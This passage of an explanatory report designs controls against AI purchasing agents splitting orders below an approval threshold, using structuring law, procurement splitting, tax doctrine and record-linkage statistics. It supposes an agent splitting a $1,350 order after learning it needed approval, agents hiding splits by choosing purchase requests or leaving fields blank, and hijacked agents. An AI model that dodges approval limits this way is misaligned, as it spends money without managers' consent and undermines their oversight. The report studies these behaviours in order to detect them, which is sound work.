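| Seizure of the money | A judge finds probable cause |
| Civil forfeiture, which lets the government keep the money | Structuring is more likely than not |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a suspicious activity report, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, which FinCEN and four banking regulators issued in October 2025. First Bank would not have to file one just because the restaurant owner deposited $9,000 on both Tuesday and Wednesday. It would have a much stronger reason to file if the owner had arrived with $11,000, learned that depositing it all would trigger a currency transaction report,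 and taken $2,000 back.

The document clarifies existing law without changing it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, describes it as part of a wider effort to focus reporting on serious risks. The summary cites Treasury Under Secretary Hurley, who called the time and money spent on reporting structuring by legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

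### Millions of reports

Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million currency transaction reports in 2025, roughly 59,000 a day, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). They also filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. The letter cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of currency reports. It also cites a 2018 banking industry study in which about 4% of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries.

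The committee's leaders wrote the letter to argue for higher thresholds. These percentages probably understate the system's value, because an unopened report may help a later investigation and the prospect of a report may deter some criminals. The figures also don't measure how much structuring banks miss. But they show that a mechanical rule can produce far more reports than investigators use, even when it adds up transactions correctly.

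Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports. *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the currency threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The House committee advanced its own bill in 2026. In July, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that Treasury officials might raise the thresholds but had not included this in a related rule proposal. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank had known a customer (*Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, PYMNTS, 2026). The general threshold was then still $10,000.

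Some businesses near the Mexican border have a much lower reporting threshold. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises government rules, describes an order that, from March to September 2026, required money services businesses in listed border areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, wrote in September that certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico had to report transactions in the same range.

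Splitting takes more work when the reporting threshold is lower. Someone with $27,000 needs three transactions to stay at or below $10,000 each, but 28 to keep each one below $1,000. However, a lower threshold also means that many more ordinary transactions require a report.

### Seizures based on patterns

The best evidence on enforcement against structuring comes from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The audit reviewed seizures of bank accounts by IRS criminal investigators, who could seize an account on suspicion of structuring. The government could then keep the money without convicting the owner of a crime.

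The auditors drew a random sample from 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main basis for a civil seizure. In 278 cases, they could determine the source of the money or whether it was linked to other crimes. In 252 of these (91%), they found no evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the remaining 231 cases, the government had seized and kept $17.1 million.

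Structuring is an offence even when the money is lawful, as the IRS pointed out in its response to the audit, so the 91% figure doesn't show that those owners were innocent. In 141 of the 229 reviewed interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000. Many of these people may have committed the offence, although an owner who kept transactions small because of limited insurance could truthfully say the same things.

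The 91% figure instead measures how often the seizures missed their main target. The programme was officially meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, but it mostly took money from people with no known connection to one. The sample included only cases that ended in a seizure, so it can't show how common structuring is or what share of structurers have lawful money.

The audit also shows how little a pattern can reveal about intent. The auditors examined warrant applications and similar documents from 235 investigations:

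- 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000.
- 86% listed transactions on consecutive days.
- 37% included same-day transactions that banks had added up and reported anyway.
- 29% included individual transactions above $10,000, which suggests that the owner wasn't always trying to avoid reports.
- 3% used an interview with the owner from before the seizure.

Investigators usually interviewed owners only after taking the money, partly to keep them from moving it first, so the judges who approved the warrants rarely knew the owners' explanations. In 54 of the 229 interviews, owners gave reasonable explanations, such as insurance limits or withdrawals to buy stock. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

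Courts had little opportunity to correct mistakes. Only one owner in the 252 cases pursued her case to a judgment, and she won because the government missed a filing deadline. Agencies that took part in an investigation could receive up to 80% of the proceeds, which gave them a financial incentive to seize money.

In October 2014, shortly before *The New York Times* published an article on the seizures, the IRS stopped pursuing forfeiture of lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced its own restrictions in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, though the number had been falling since 2012. The IRS later wrote to about 1,860 owners to explain how they could ask for their money back.

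Congress wrote the restriction on the IRS into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The agency may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. Structuring lawful money to avoid a report remains an offence.

### What a bank has that an agent system may lack

Banking law can use a simple aggregation rule because a bank usually has a verified customer, a fixed period and an amount of money to add up.

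A bank links transactions through accounts and identity checks. The border order required businesses to verify a customer's identity and record details such as a driver's licence number; writing "known customer" was not enough. An agent's identifier, however, may be seconds old, and one party may control thousands of accounts. A company can come close to knowing its agents as a bank knows its customers if it registers them and traces which agents created them. But the Treasury's idea of giving weight to long relationships would be difficult to apply to a sub-agent that exists for a single job.

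A bank adds up the transactions made on the same business day, whether or not they are related. Two unrelated deposits on Monday go into one total, but a single sum deposited half on Monday and half on Tuesday is divided between two. An agent's task may last ten minutes or three months, so any fixed window will split some tasks and combine others.

The aggregation rule suits spending limits as well as cash deposits. It is less useful for approval rules on deleting files or sharing confidential documents, because there may be no meaningful total to compare with a threshold.

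The consequences of a false merge also differ. If a bank adds up two unrelated deposits, the government gets an unnecessary form, but the customer still has the money in the account. If a company adds up two unrelated purchases, one of them may have to wait for a manager's approval.

Companies have one advantage over banks because they can send all their agents' orders through one gateway, while a bank can't see what a customer deposits at another bank.

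### The two devices in Cases 2 and 5

In Case 2, the agent splits a $1,350 order into three orders of $450. As with the restaurant owner's deposits, a daily total reveals the split only if the agent places all three orders on the same day. The company could instead add up the orders placed while the employee's purchase request is open, a period that would suit the task better than a business day.

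The agent would not break a rule modelled on the structuring offence if it split the order for an innocent reason, but the company would still spend $1,350 without a manager's consent.

Purpose matters more when the company decides what to do about the agent. It might correct the agent's instructions after an innocent split, but suspend its purchasing permission after a deliberate one. Like the deposits, the three $450 orders don't show whether the split was deliberate, but the agent's log might. In 40% of the documents that TIGTA's auditors examined, investigators had used interviews with bank employees, who might remember a customer taking back cash after learning about a report. A log could similarly show that the agent requested the full $1,350, learned that it needed approval, withdrew the request and then placed three smaller orders.

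In Case 5, the aggregation rule combines the two departments' $450 orders if the "person" is the company, but keeps them separate if each department counts as a "person". FinCEN's approach to companies with a common owner suggests looking at how the departments operate as well as who owns them. Separate budgets and purchase requests would be good reasons to keep the orders separate. The case for combining them would be stronger if one department regularly paid for the other's equipment.

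Case 5 would not violate a rule based on purpose, because nobody split a purchase. But a detector based only on suspicious patterns might flag the orders, since both are just below the $500 threshold and came on the same day. Before blocking either order, the company should check the purchase requests or ask the two departments why they need the item.

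## Split purchases and multi-step deals: legal tests for treating several acts as one

A bank can add up one customer's cash transactions for one day, but many limits have no such obvious total. Public buyers, tax courts and securities regulators often lack one when they have to decide whether several acts are really one, so they look at the need behind the acts, any plan that connects them, how much they depend on each other and how much time separates them.

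### Dividing a public purchase

Governments apply stricter procedures to larger purchases. In the US, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) generally lets agencies use simplified procedures up to $350,000, and even simpler ones up to $15,000. An official who needs $40,000 of furniture could avoid the rules for purchases over $15,000 by placing four orders of $10,000, much like the agent in Case 2.

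*13.003 Policy* (2025), the FAR's rule on splitting, bars officials from breaking down "requirements" above a threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" use simplified procedures or avoid the rules for larger purchases. The threshold therefore applies to the agency's total need rather than to each order. The word "merely" leaves room for divisions made for a genuine reason, such as needs that arise months apart.

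The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has since reworded the rule. Part 13 of its *FAR Overhaul* covers noncommercial purchases and Part 12 covers commercial ones, and both keep the word "merely". *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the overhaul's interim texts.

The EU rule depends less on motive than the US rule does. Article 5 of the 2014 procurement directive (*Methods for calculating the estimated value of procurement*) bars a public buyer from subdividing a purchase "with the effect of" keeping it outside the directive, unless objective reasons justify the division. An official who splits a purchase carelessly could therefore break the EU rule without breaking the US one.

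A buyer's stated intentions may not be enough, either. According to the introduction to *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a buyer that wants to treat the parts of a contract mixing several kinds of purchase as indivisible needs objective evidence, such as a single building that contains both public offices and a privately operated car park.

Article 5 also lets a buyer divide a project into lots for different suppliers, but the total value of the lots determines whether the buyer must follow the directive's procedures. This is a good model for Case 2. If three suppliers have one unit each in stock, the agent has a good reason to place three $450 orders, but it still needs the manager's approval for the $1,350 total. Under the US wording, that reason could also excuse the agent from getting approval.

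The directive makes an exception for small lots. A buyer can award a supplies or services lot outside its procedures if the lot is worth less than €80,000 and all such lots together make up no more than 20% of the total. In a €1 million project, two lots of €70,000 would qualify, but a third would bring the exempt total to €210,000 and exceed the cap. A company could similarly exempt an agent's minor purchases within an approved project. With a 20% cap, only $270 of the $1,350 in Case 2 could be exempt, so none of the $450 orders would qualify.

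For regular purchases, Article 5 uses the total over 12 months. A department that orders $450 of printer supplies every month would have a total of $5,400. An approval rule that worked the same way could require one approval a year instead of 12 or none.

The directive normally requires an organisation to add up the purchases of all its operational units, but a unit that is independently responsible for its procurement may estimate the value of its purchases separately. In Case 5, the two $450 orders would therefore be counted separately if each department controls its own purchasing. Sharing a procurement agent shouldn't change this, because the agent only carries out the departments' decisions.

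### What a cluster below a threshold reveals

Researchers can detect avoidance of these rules by looking for bunching, an unusual concentration of purchases just below a threshold. Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, studied more than 45,000 Czech procurement projects from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. A reform in July 2006 created new thresholds below which officials could choose which companies to invite, as long as they invited at least five. Officials also estimated each project's value themselves.

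The researchers sorted projects into bands of 250,000 koruna (about $12,500) by estimated value. They then fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold. The curve shows how many projects to expect in those bands without manipulation. If Cⱼ is the actual number in band j and Ĉⱼ is the expected number, the excess is

b = Σ(Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ) / average Ĉⱼ.

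A value of 2 means the number of extra projects in the three bands combined is twice the number expected in one band. A second method compared the same bands before and after the reform, in case some project values had always been common.

| Type of purchase | Extra projects below the threshold | Excess (b) | Increase in the top band after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.4 | 156% |
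| Goods | 282 | 2.0 | 113% |
| Services | 501 | 3.0 | 182% |

The extra projects equal about 11% of projects that used the new simplified procedure. In 2005, before the reform, none of the three types had a statistically significant excess. The construction cluster stayed at the official threshold as prices changed, so it is unlikely that agencies just happened to need projects of that size.

These figures come from a conference draft. The published article, *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), also finds bunching, but less in goods than in construction and services. Among manipulated contracts, companies with anonymous owners were three times as likely to win. This suggests some officials were steering work to favoured companies rather than just saving time.

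Bunching is strong evidence that manipulation occurs in a population, but much weaker evidence that any one purchase was manipulated. Without manipulation, the three bands would contain about three of the units in which b is measured, so the share of projects there that are extra is roughly b / (b + 3). That is 76% for construction, 50% for services and 40% for goods. An investigator who accused every buyer of goods in those bands would be wrong more often than right. The seizures of bank accounts described in the previous section relied heavily on such patterns.

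Bunching also doesn't show how a buyer got below the threshold. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes splitting a contract from lowering its estimated value. With a threshold of $7,112, for example, a Colombian official could reduce a $7,250 estimate to $6,900 or divide the purchase into two contracts. Splitting is illegal in Colombia, but lowering the estimate is not.

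The study used more than 115,000 national government contracts from 2018 to early 2024. It compared buyers with similar budgets who faced different thresholds because they fell on opposite sides of a budget cut-off. Buyers subject to the lower threshold had 931 more contracts just below it than the comparison group, and 889 fewer just above it.

To find splits, the researchers looked for contracts of the same type from the same buyer that came within seven days of each other, had similar durations and differed in value by no more than 30%. This rule flagged only 124 of the 931 extra contracts. Most of the other 807 probably came from lowered estimates, although the researchers call their rule naive because it misses splits into unequal parts or over longer periods. The rule would catch the three orders in Case 2, but it would also flag the two in Case 5 if it treated the whole company as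 one buyer.

Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm to outcomes such as the number of bidders or how often the same supplier won. Colombian officials have to hold an auction both above and below the threshold, while the Czech reform let officials choose whom to invite. The harm from avoiding a limit therefore seems to depend on what the limit prevents.

A company could use bunching to audit its agents. It might introduce the $500 approval rule in half its departments and compare the number of orders between $450 and $499 in the two halves. A cluster in the departments with the rule would be a good reason to examine the agents' instructions and logs, but not to block a particular $450 order. Agents could still split purchases without creating a cluster, because nine orders of $150 also add up to $1,350 without coming near the threshold.

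### Three tests from tax law

US tax law has a more general way to combine acts, which also works when there is no total to compare with a threshold. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can treat formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the overall result. Courts use three tests:

- **Binding commitment:** when the first step took place, someone was already legally obliged to take the later ones.
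- **End result:** the parties intended from the start to take all the steps to reach a particular outcome.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the steps depend on each other so closely that one would have been pointless without the rest.

The tests gave different results in *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner*, a 1982 federal appeals case. McDonald's had taken over restaurants from a group of franchise owners and paid in its own shares. The owners wanted cash, so the agreement gave them a way to sell the shares to the public, and they sold nearly all of them about six months later. If the sale was a separate transaction, the takeover was a merger in which the owners kept a stake. If it was part of the same transaction, McDonald's had in effect bought the restaurants outright, which gave it a tax advantage.

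The owners were not obliged to sell their shares, so the steps were separate under the binding commitment test. But they had intended to sell from the beginning and would not have agreed to the takeover without being able to. The appeals court therefore combined the steps under the other two tests and reversed the Tax Court's decision.

The binding commitment test is narrow, but it helps when someone has to classify the first step before the later ones happen. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a company transferred its shares in a subsidiary to its shareholders in two stages, about two years apart. The Supreme Court would not treat the first transfer as part of a larger transaction without a binding commitment to complete that transaction, partly because the first transfer's tax treatment could not stay uncertain indefinitely.

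An approval system faces a similar problem, because when the first $450 order arrives in Case 2, the other two may exist only in the agent's plan. Agents rarely have a binding commitment to place later orders, so this test would almost never combine purchases. A running total avoids the problem by letting the first order through and sending the second to a manager. This works for purchases because the first order does little harm by itself, but the manager's review would come too late if the first step deleted the only copy of a file.

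The end result and mutual interdependence tests can also give different results. Suppose the agent in Case 2 planned from the start to buy three identical monitors for three employees. The orders count as one under the end result test because the agent planned them together, but they stay separate under the mutual interdependence test because each monitor is useful without the others.

The mutual interdependence test is more useful for actions that have no price. An agent might make an empty folder public and then move a confidential report into it. The first step has little purpose without the second, so a person asked to approve either one should see both.

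### Time gaps as safe harbours

Companies that sell shares or other securities in the US generally have to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), unless an exemption applies. Under the integration doctrine, several offerings can be treated as one. The doctrine is meant to stop companies from artificially dividing one offering into several to qualify for exemptions, as the law firm O’Melveny explains in *Overview of New Securities Act Rule 152 on Integration* (2021).

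The SEC formerly used a five-factor test to decide whether to treat several securities offerings as one. The factors were whether the offerings belonged to one financing plan, involved the same class of securities, took place at about the same time, brought in the same kind of payment and had the same general purpose. No factor was decisive, so companies could find it hard to predict the result.

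The SEC replaced this approach in November 2020 with a new version of Rule 152. According to Carlton Fields' *SEC Deep-Sixes Offering Integration Test*, offerings remain separate if each one meets the registration requirements or qualifies for its own exemption. The rule also contains safe harbours, which are conditions that guarantee separate treatment. One generally applies when a new offering begins at least 30 days after the last one ended. The main safe harbour for private offerings previously required six months.

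Olshan's *The SEC Rebuilds the Integration Principles Guiding Concurrent Private and Public Offerings* explains that a registered offering can follow a completed private one without the 30-day wait if the private offering was not allowed to use general solicitation, such as public advertising. If it was allowed to, the company usually has to wait unless it sold only to certain large investors. The wait makes sense because public advertising for the private offering could attract buyers for the registered one.

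A fixed gap is easy to check and gives companies certainty, but it also lets those trying to evade the rule know how long to wait. The SEC's older Rule 155, as reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 230.155*, therefore denied its safe harbour to any plan or scheme to evade registration, even one that technically complied. Rule 152 has a similar exception.

Waiting 30 days may hurt a company that needs money, but an agent can schedule its next order for day 31, and the delay does little harm if nobody needs the goods urgently. A time-gap test alone is therefore a weak defence against agents splitting purchases, and a company should not apply it while the employee's purchase request remains open.

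The company should also measure the gap from the latest order, as Rule 152 measures it from the end of the previous offering. With a 30-day gap, orders on 1 March, 20 March and 8 April would be linked because only 19 days separate each order from the next. A limit that restarted each calendar month would separate the April order. But a 30-day gap could keep regular orders linked forever, so the rule should cover only orders for the same need.

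### Four questions for Cases 2 and 5

These legal rules suggest four questions that a company can ask about agent requests:

| Question | Case 2: one $1,350 purchase | Case 5: two departments' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent settle on the later orders before placing the first? | Yes, if it planned to buy three units | No |
| Would one order make sense without the others? | Yes, if each unit works alone | Yes |
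| Did one need prompt them all? | Yes | No, each department had its own |
| How much time passed? | Perhaps a few minutes | Less than a day |

Only the questions about the plan and the need distinguish the split purchase from the two departments' orders. If the company relied on whether each order made sense alone, it would probably miss the split purchase, and if it relied on time, it would probably combine the departments' orders. A short gap between orders is therefore weak evidence that they belong together, although a long gap can be reasonable evidence that they don't.

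An approval rule should apply whatever the agent intended, so the need is usually the better basis for it. If an agent orders one monitor, notices that the request was for three, and then orders the other two, these could count as separate decisions under the end result test, but all three monitors serve one need.

Testing by need shifts some of the risk to employees, who could submit three purchase requests for one monitor each. The company can check whether the same employee or department keeps making similar requests, or add up regular purchases over 12 months as the EU does. Some genuine changes will still be hard to classify. For example, if a new colleague joins a week later and needs a monitor, the second request looks like a split but comes from a separate need.

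### The agent's plan as evidence

Courts usually have to infer what people planned from their contracts, correspondence and later conduct, but a company may be able to read its agent's plan directly, because many agents write task lists. Their logs also contain messages to sub-agents, requests for quotes and scheduled jobs. In Case 2, a request for the price of three units, sent before the first order, would show that the agent already intended to buy all three.

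The system should save these records, timestamped, outside the agent's control so the agent can't rewrite its plan after placing an order. A job already scheduled to place the second order is better evidence than a later message from the agent calling that order a new idea.

A missing plan proves little, because an agent may choose its steps as it works or leave its intentions out of the log. A single plan may also cover several tasks. In Case 5, the procurement agent's list for the day could include both departments' orders, although they are unrelated. The system should therefore check which purchase request each item in the plan serves before adding up the amounts.

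A company could also require the agent to estimate the total cost of each purchase request before it places any orders. The EU directive similarly fixes a purchase's estimated value when the buyer invites bids or otherwise begins the process. An estimate of $1,350 would send Case 2 to a manager before the agent spent anything. But the Czech and Colombian officials also made their own estimates, and many kept them just below the threshold. So the system would still need to add up the actual orders.

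## Deciding under uncertainty: evidence weights, thresholds and the cost of errors

Adding up orders is easy once a system has identified which ones belong together, but the evidence for that is often incomplete. Two orders may go to the same payee within minutes, while one of them lacks the purchase request that would show whether they belong together. Statisticians have long faced a similar problem in record linkage, where they decide whether two records, such as a birth certificate and a hospital file, refer to the same person.

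The standard method comes from *Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969). It can match records of events as well as people, which makes it suitable for tasks. For example, *Probabilistic Record Linkage of 2 Gun Violence Datasets* uses it to decide whether two records describe the same incident.

### Turning signals into weights

For each signal, the model uses the probability m that the signal agrees when two records truly match and the probability u that it agrees when they don't. Agreement adds a weight of log₂(m/u) to the case for a match. Disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

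The table uses assumed values for two orders that may be parts of one purchase:

| Signal | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payee | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 5.57 | −4.29 |
| Similar amount | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 3.00 | −2.17 |
| Sent within an hour | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 3.81 | −1.66 |

If all three signals agree, their weights add up to 12.38. Adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, since 47.5 × 8 × 14 = 5,320 and log₂ 5,320 is 12.38. All three signals are therefore 5,320 times as likely to agree for parts of one purchase as for unrelated orders.

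That is not yet the probability of a match, which also depends on how common matches are. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free record-linkage program, explains the conversion. If one pair of orders in 1,000 belongs together, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and

odds of a match = 5,320 × 1/999 ≈ 5.33, so probability = 5.33 / 6.33 ≈ 84%.

If one pair in 20 belonged together, the same evidence would give 99.6%. A system can raise the prior by comparing only orders that share a root grant or a department, a step known as blocking, but this can also hide some true matches. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two records for Marie Curie, one under the name Salomea Skłodowska, that the system never compares because they have no field in common. A restarted agent with a fresh root grant could be missed in the same way.

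Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. The system links pairs above the upper threshold, treats pairs below the lower one as separate, and sends the rest to a person for review. For any chosen limits on the two error rates, their rule minimizes the number of pairs sent for review.

*(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review by Binette and Steorts (2022), reports that real systems often fail to meet those error rates. When officials matched the 1990 US census against a follow-up survey, they chose thresholds by looking through lists of candidate pairs. A safer method is to have people classify a sample of pairs and then measure the errors at each threshold.

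### When signals repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent once the true answer is known. Purchases often break this assumption. Suppose a supplier sells mostly one model of chair, so 40% rather than 10% of unrelated orders to that supplier have similar amounts. The ratio for the amount falls from 8 to 2, and the probability of a match falls from 84% to 57%. If the company also sends its orders to each supplier in batches, half of those unrelated orders might arrive within an hour of each other. The ratio for timing would then fall from 14 to 1.4, and the probability of a match would fall to 12%.

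*A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage* (Daggy, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reports this problem in a county health department's registry of about 779,000 patient records. Records that agreed on telephone number tended to agree on zip code too. A model that treated the two fields as independent declared 1,152 pairs to be matches, while one that allowed for their dependence declared 1,082. The researchers didn't check which pairs were true matches, but they thought the extra ones were likely to include false merges.

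To find such connections, they compared how often both signals in each pair agreed with how often the independent model predicted they would. A company could do the same with its orders and then treat payee and amount as one signal with four possible results. Allowing for these connections matters less when the signals are good at separating matches from non-matches. An earlier version of Binette and Steorts' review, *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), describes a study in which doing so improved accuracy only when the signals were poor at this.

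### Rare splits and frequent false alarms

A detector can catch nearly every split purchase and still be wrong almost every time it raises a flag. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are real splits, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 10% of the other cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real splits | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other cases | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,085 | 89,915 | 100,000 |

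Only 95 of the 10,085 flags (0.9%) are correct. Catching every split would add just five correct flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help far more, because only about 100 false flags would remain and roughly half of all flags would be correct.

Published tests can hide this problem by including too many attacks. In the 11 evaluations examined by *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. The paper then calculates how its own detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions contained a successful attack. One detector had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its flags would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. That percentage ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. Similarly,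 a department that regularly places similar orders would produce more false alarms than one with varied purchases.

People who review flags can also misjudge them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. People tend to neglect the 1% and overestimate the risk. A manager who hears that a detector "catches 95% of splits" could make the same mistake, so the review screen should show how often similar flags have been right.

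Coincidental matches also become more numerous as the number of records grows, because n records form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) studied about 126 million vote records from the 2012 US presidential election, which form roughly 8 quadrillion pairs. About three million pairs had the same first name, last name and date of birth. The paper estimated that different people had cast about 97% of the votes in such matches, even though a match on all three fields looks like strong evidence of double voting.

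### Why chains of matches go wrong

Similarity isn't transitive. A may match B, and B may match C, even though A and C clearly differ. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. One has a Portland address, one has a Seattle address and one has no address. The incomplete record matches both others because nothing in it conflicts with them. If the system merges every chain of matching records, it will treat the two restaurants as one.

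An order for "office furniture" with no purchase request could similarly connect one department's chairs to another's desks. *Transforming Pairwise Duplicates to Entity Clusters for High-quality Duplicate Detection* (2019) points out that chaining ignores evidence against a match. Chaining would therefore join the two purchases even if the system had compared them directly and found that they didn't match.

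There are several ways to limit the damage:

| Method | How it groups requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Joins all requests that a chain of matches connects | One false match can merge two large groups |
| Best match only | Puts each request in the group of its closest match | Can divide a large task |
| Verified merge | Starts with best matches, then compares several members of two groups before joining them | Needs more comparisons and fairly accurate matches |
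| Density-based clustering | Favours groups with many internal links and cuts isolated bridges between them | Often needs labelled examples for tuning |

Pavani and colleagues tested the first three methods on six datasets. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset of five million records, F1 was 0.667 with best matches but only 0.002 with chaining. On a set of academic references with an accurate matcher, however, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by finding links that best matches had missed.

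Verified merging compares up to three typical records from each group and keeps the groups apart if any comparison fails. It scored 0.972 on a set of place names, compared with 0.889 for best matches and 0.771 for chaining. It did worse than best matches on a music dataset where about half the original links were wrong, so checking can't fully compensate for a poor matcher.

Lauren and colleagues compared 11 clustering methods. The best density-based ones cut linkage errors by up to 66% relative to chaining, and by 37% on 6.9 million records from South Africa's HIV cohort. Most of the gain came from finding missed matches rather than from separating false merges. These methods involve some randomness, although over 99% of groups stayed the same across repeated runs of the most stable one. A company should fix the random seed so it can reproduce a decision if someone challenges it.

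Pavani and colleagues also used vetoes, which rule out a match when both records contain an identifier and the identifiers clearly differ. On a restaurant dataset, vetoes raised the purity of the groups (how far each contains records of only one restaurant) from 53% to 84%. Vetoing matches between orders with different purchase requests would keep the two departments' orders apart in Case 5, but an agent that could choose the purchase request could use the veto to hide a split.

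The gateway should also ask for a missing purchase request before it places the order. Pavani and colleagues instead demand stronger evidence before linking incomplete records. This is sensible for restaurant records, but here it would let an agent avoid having its requests linked by leaving fields blank.

The company can avoid most chaining by comparing each order with a fixed record, such as a line on a purchase request, instead of with other orders. An order for "office furniture" might fit two lines, and someone would have to choose between them, but the lines would stay separate.

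### Setting thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that two requests belong together, M the cost of a false merge and S the cost of a false split. Merging them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M, and keeping them apart has an expected cost of p × S. Merging is therefore cheaper when

p > M / (M + S).

Under the $500 approval rule, a false merge might waste $10 of a manager's time, while a false split might cause an average loss of $190. The system should then add two orders together whenever p, the probability that they are the same task, exceeds 10 / 200, or 5%. A false merge can cost more when the system discards an order as a repeat. If it leaves a department without equipment and costs $950, while a false split costs $50 to return the extra item, the threshold is 950 / 1,000, or 95%. A probability of 84% would justify adding two orders together for approval but not discarding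 one.

| Decision | Result of a false merge | Result of a false split | Threshold for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up orders for approval | A manager reviews an order needlessly | A large purchase escapes approval | Low |
| Discard a repeated order | Someone never receives an item | The company pays twice | High, unless the payment is large and hard to recover |
| Continue a depth count after a restart | A legitimate new job can't delegate | A chain exceeds its limit | Low if the job could do serious damage |
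| Show an earlier refusal | An approver reads an irrelevant note | An approver doesn't know about the refusal | Very low |

The daily cap needs no threshold, because it counts every request.

Review adds a third choice. If it costs R and always finds the right answer, it is the cheapest option when

R / S < p < 1 − R / M.

A $10 review of the possible repeat would be worthwhile if the probability that it is a repeat is between 20% and about 99%. The system would place the order below that range and discard it above. Reviewers' mistakes make review less valuable and narrow the range.

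Base rates also affect these costs. Reviewing all 10,085 flags in the earlier example would cost $100,850, or about $1,060 for each split found. If an average split costs the company only $190, the company would be better off with a detector that raises fewer false alarms, even if it misses more splits.

An Indiana voting law shows what can happen when a rule does not account for the harm its errors cause. The law required officials to cancel a registration if another state had a newer one with the same name and date of birth. Goel and colleagues estimated that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. It would reduce total harm only if one double vote did more than about 300 times as much harm as one impeded vote.

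### Matching the response to the evidence

The system doesn't have to choose between ignoring a possible match and blocking the order. It can start with responses that cost an honest requester little and move to stricter ones if doubt remains:

| Response | Evidence needed | What an honest requester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Add to a shared count | A modest chance of a match | Nothing until the total reaches the limit |
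| Delay | A question that time may settle, such as whether a receipt is late | Some time |
| Ask for an explanation | A plausible match that would trigger a limit | A few minutes |
| Seek approval | A match that remains plausible after cheaper checks | A longer wait |
| Refuse | A confirmed match and a rule that forbids the combined action | The purchase, unless an appeal succeeds |

Cases 2 and 5 could both produce the three agreements in the first table, and so the same 84%. To distinguish them, the system could ask the employees who need the goods which purchase request each order serves, then check their answers against the company's records. Suppose parts of one purchase share a request line 99.5% of the time, and unrelated orders do so 0.1% of the time. A shared line would raise the probability above 99.9%, and the order would go to a manager. Different lines would lower it to below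 3%, and the order could proceed. The agent's own explanation would be much weaker evidence.

Deployed linkage systems also allow for uncertain cases. IWeb, software that Arizona's health department uses, can classify two records as a match, a non-match or unsure. In *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System*, a public health study, staff manually checked records on both sides of the threshold. The final results contained two apparent false matches and five missed matches among 6,619 comparisons. In both apparent false matches, the records agreed on name, birth date, sex and address, so the error may have been in the patient numbers that the researchers used to check the results.

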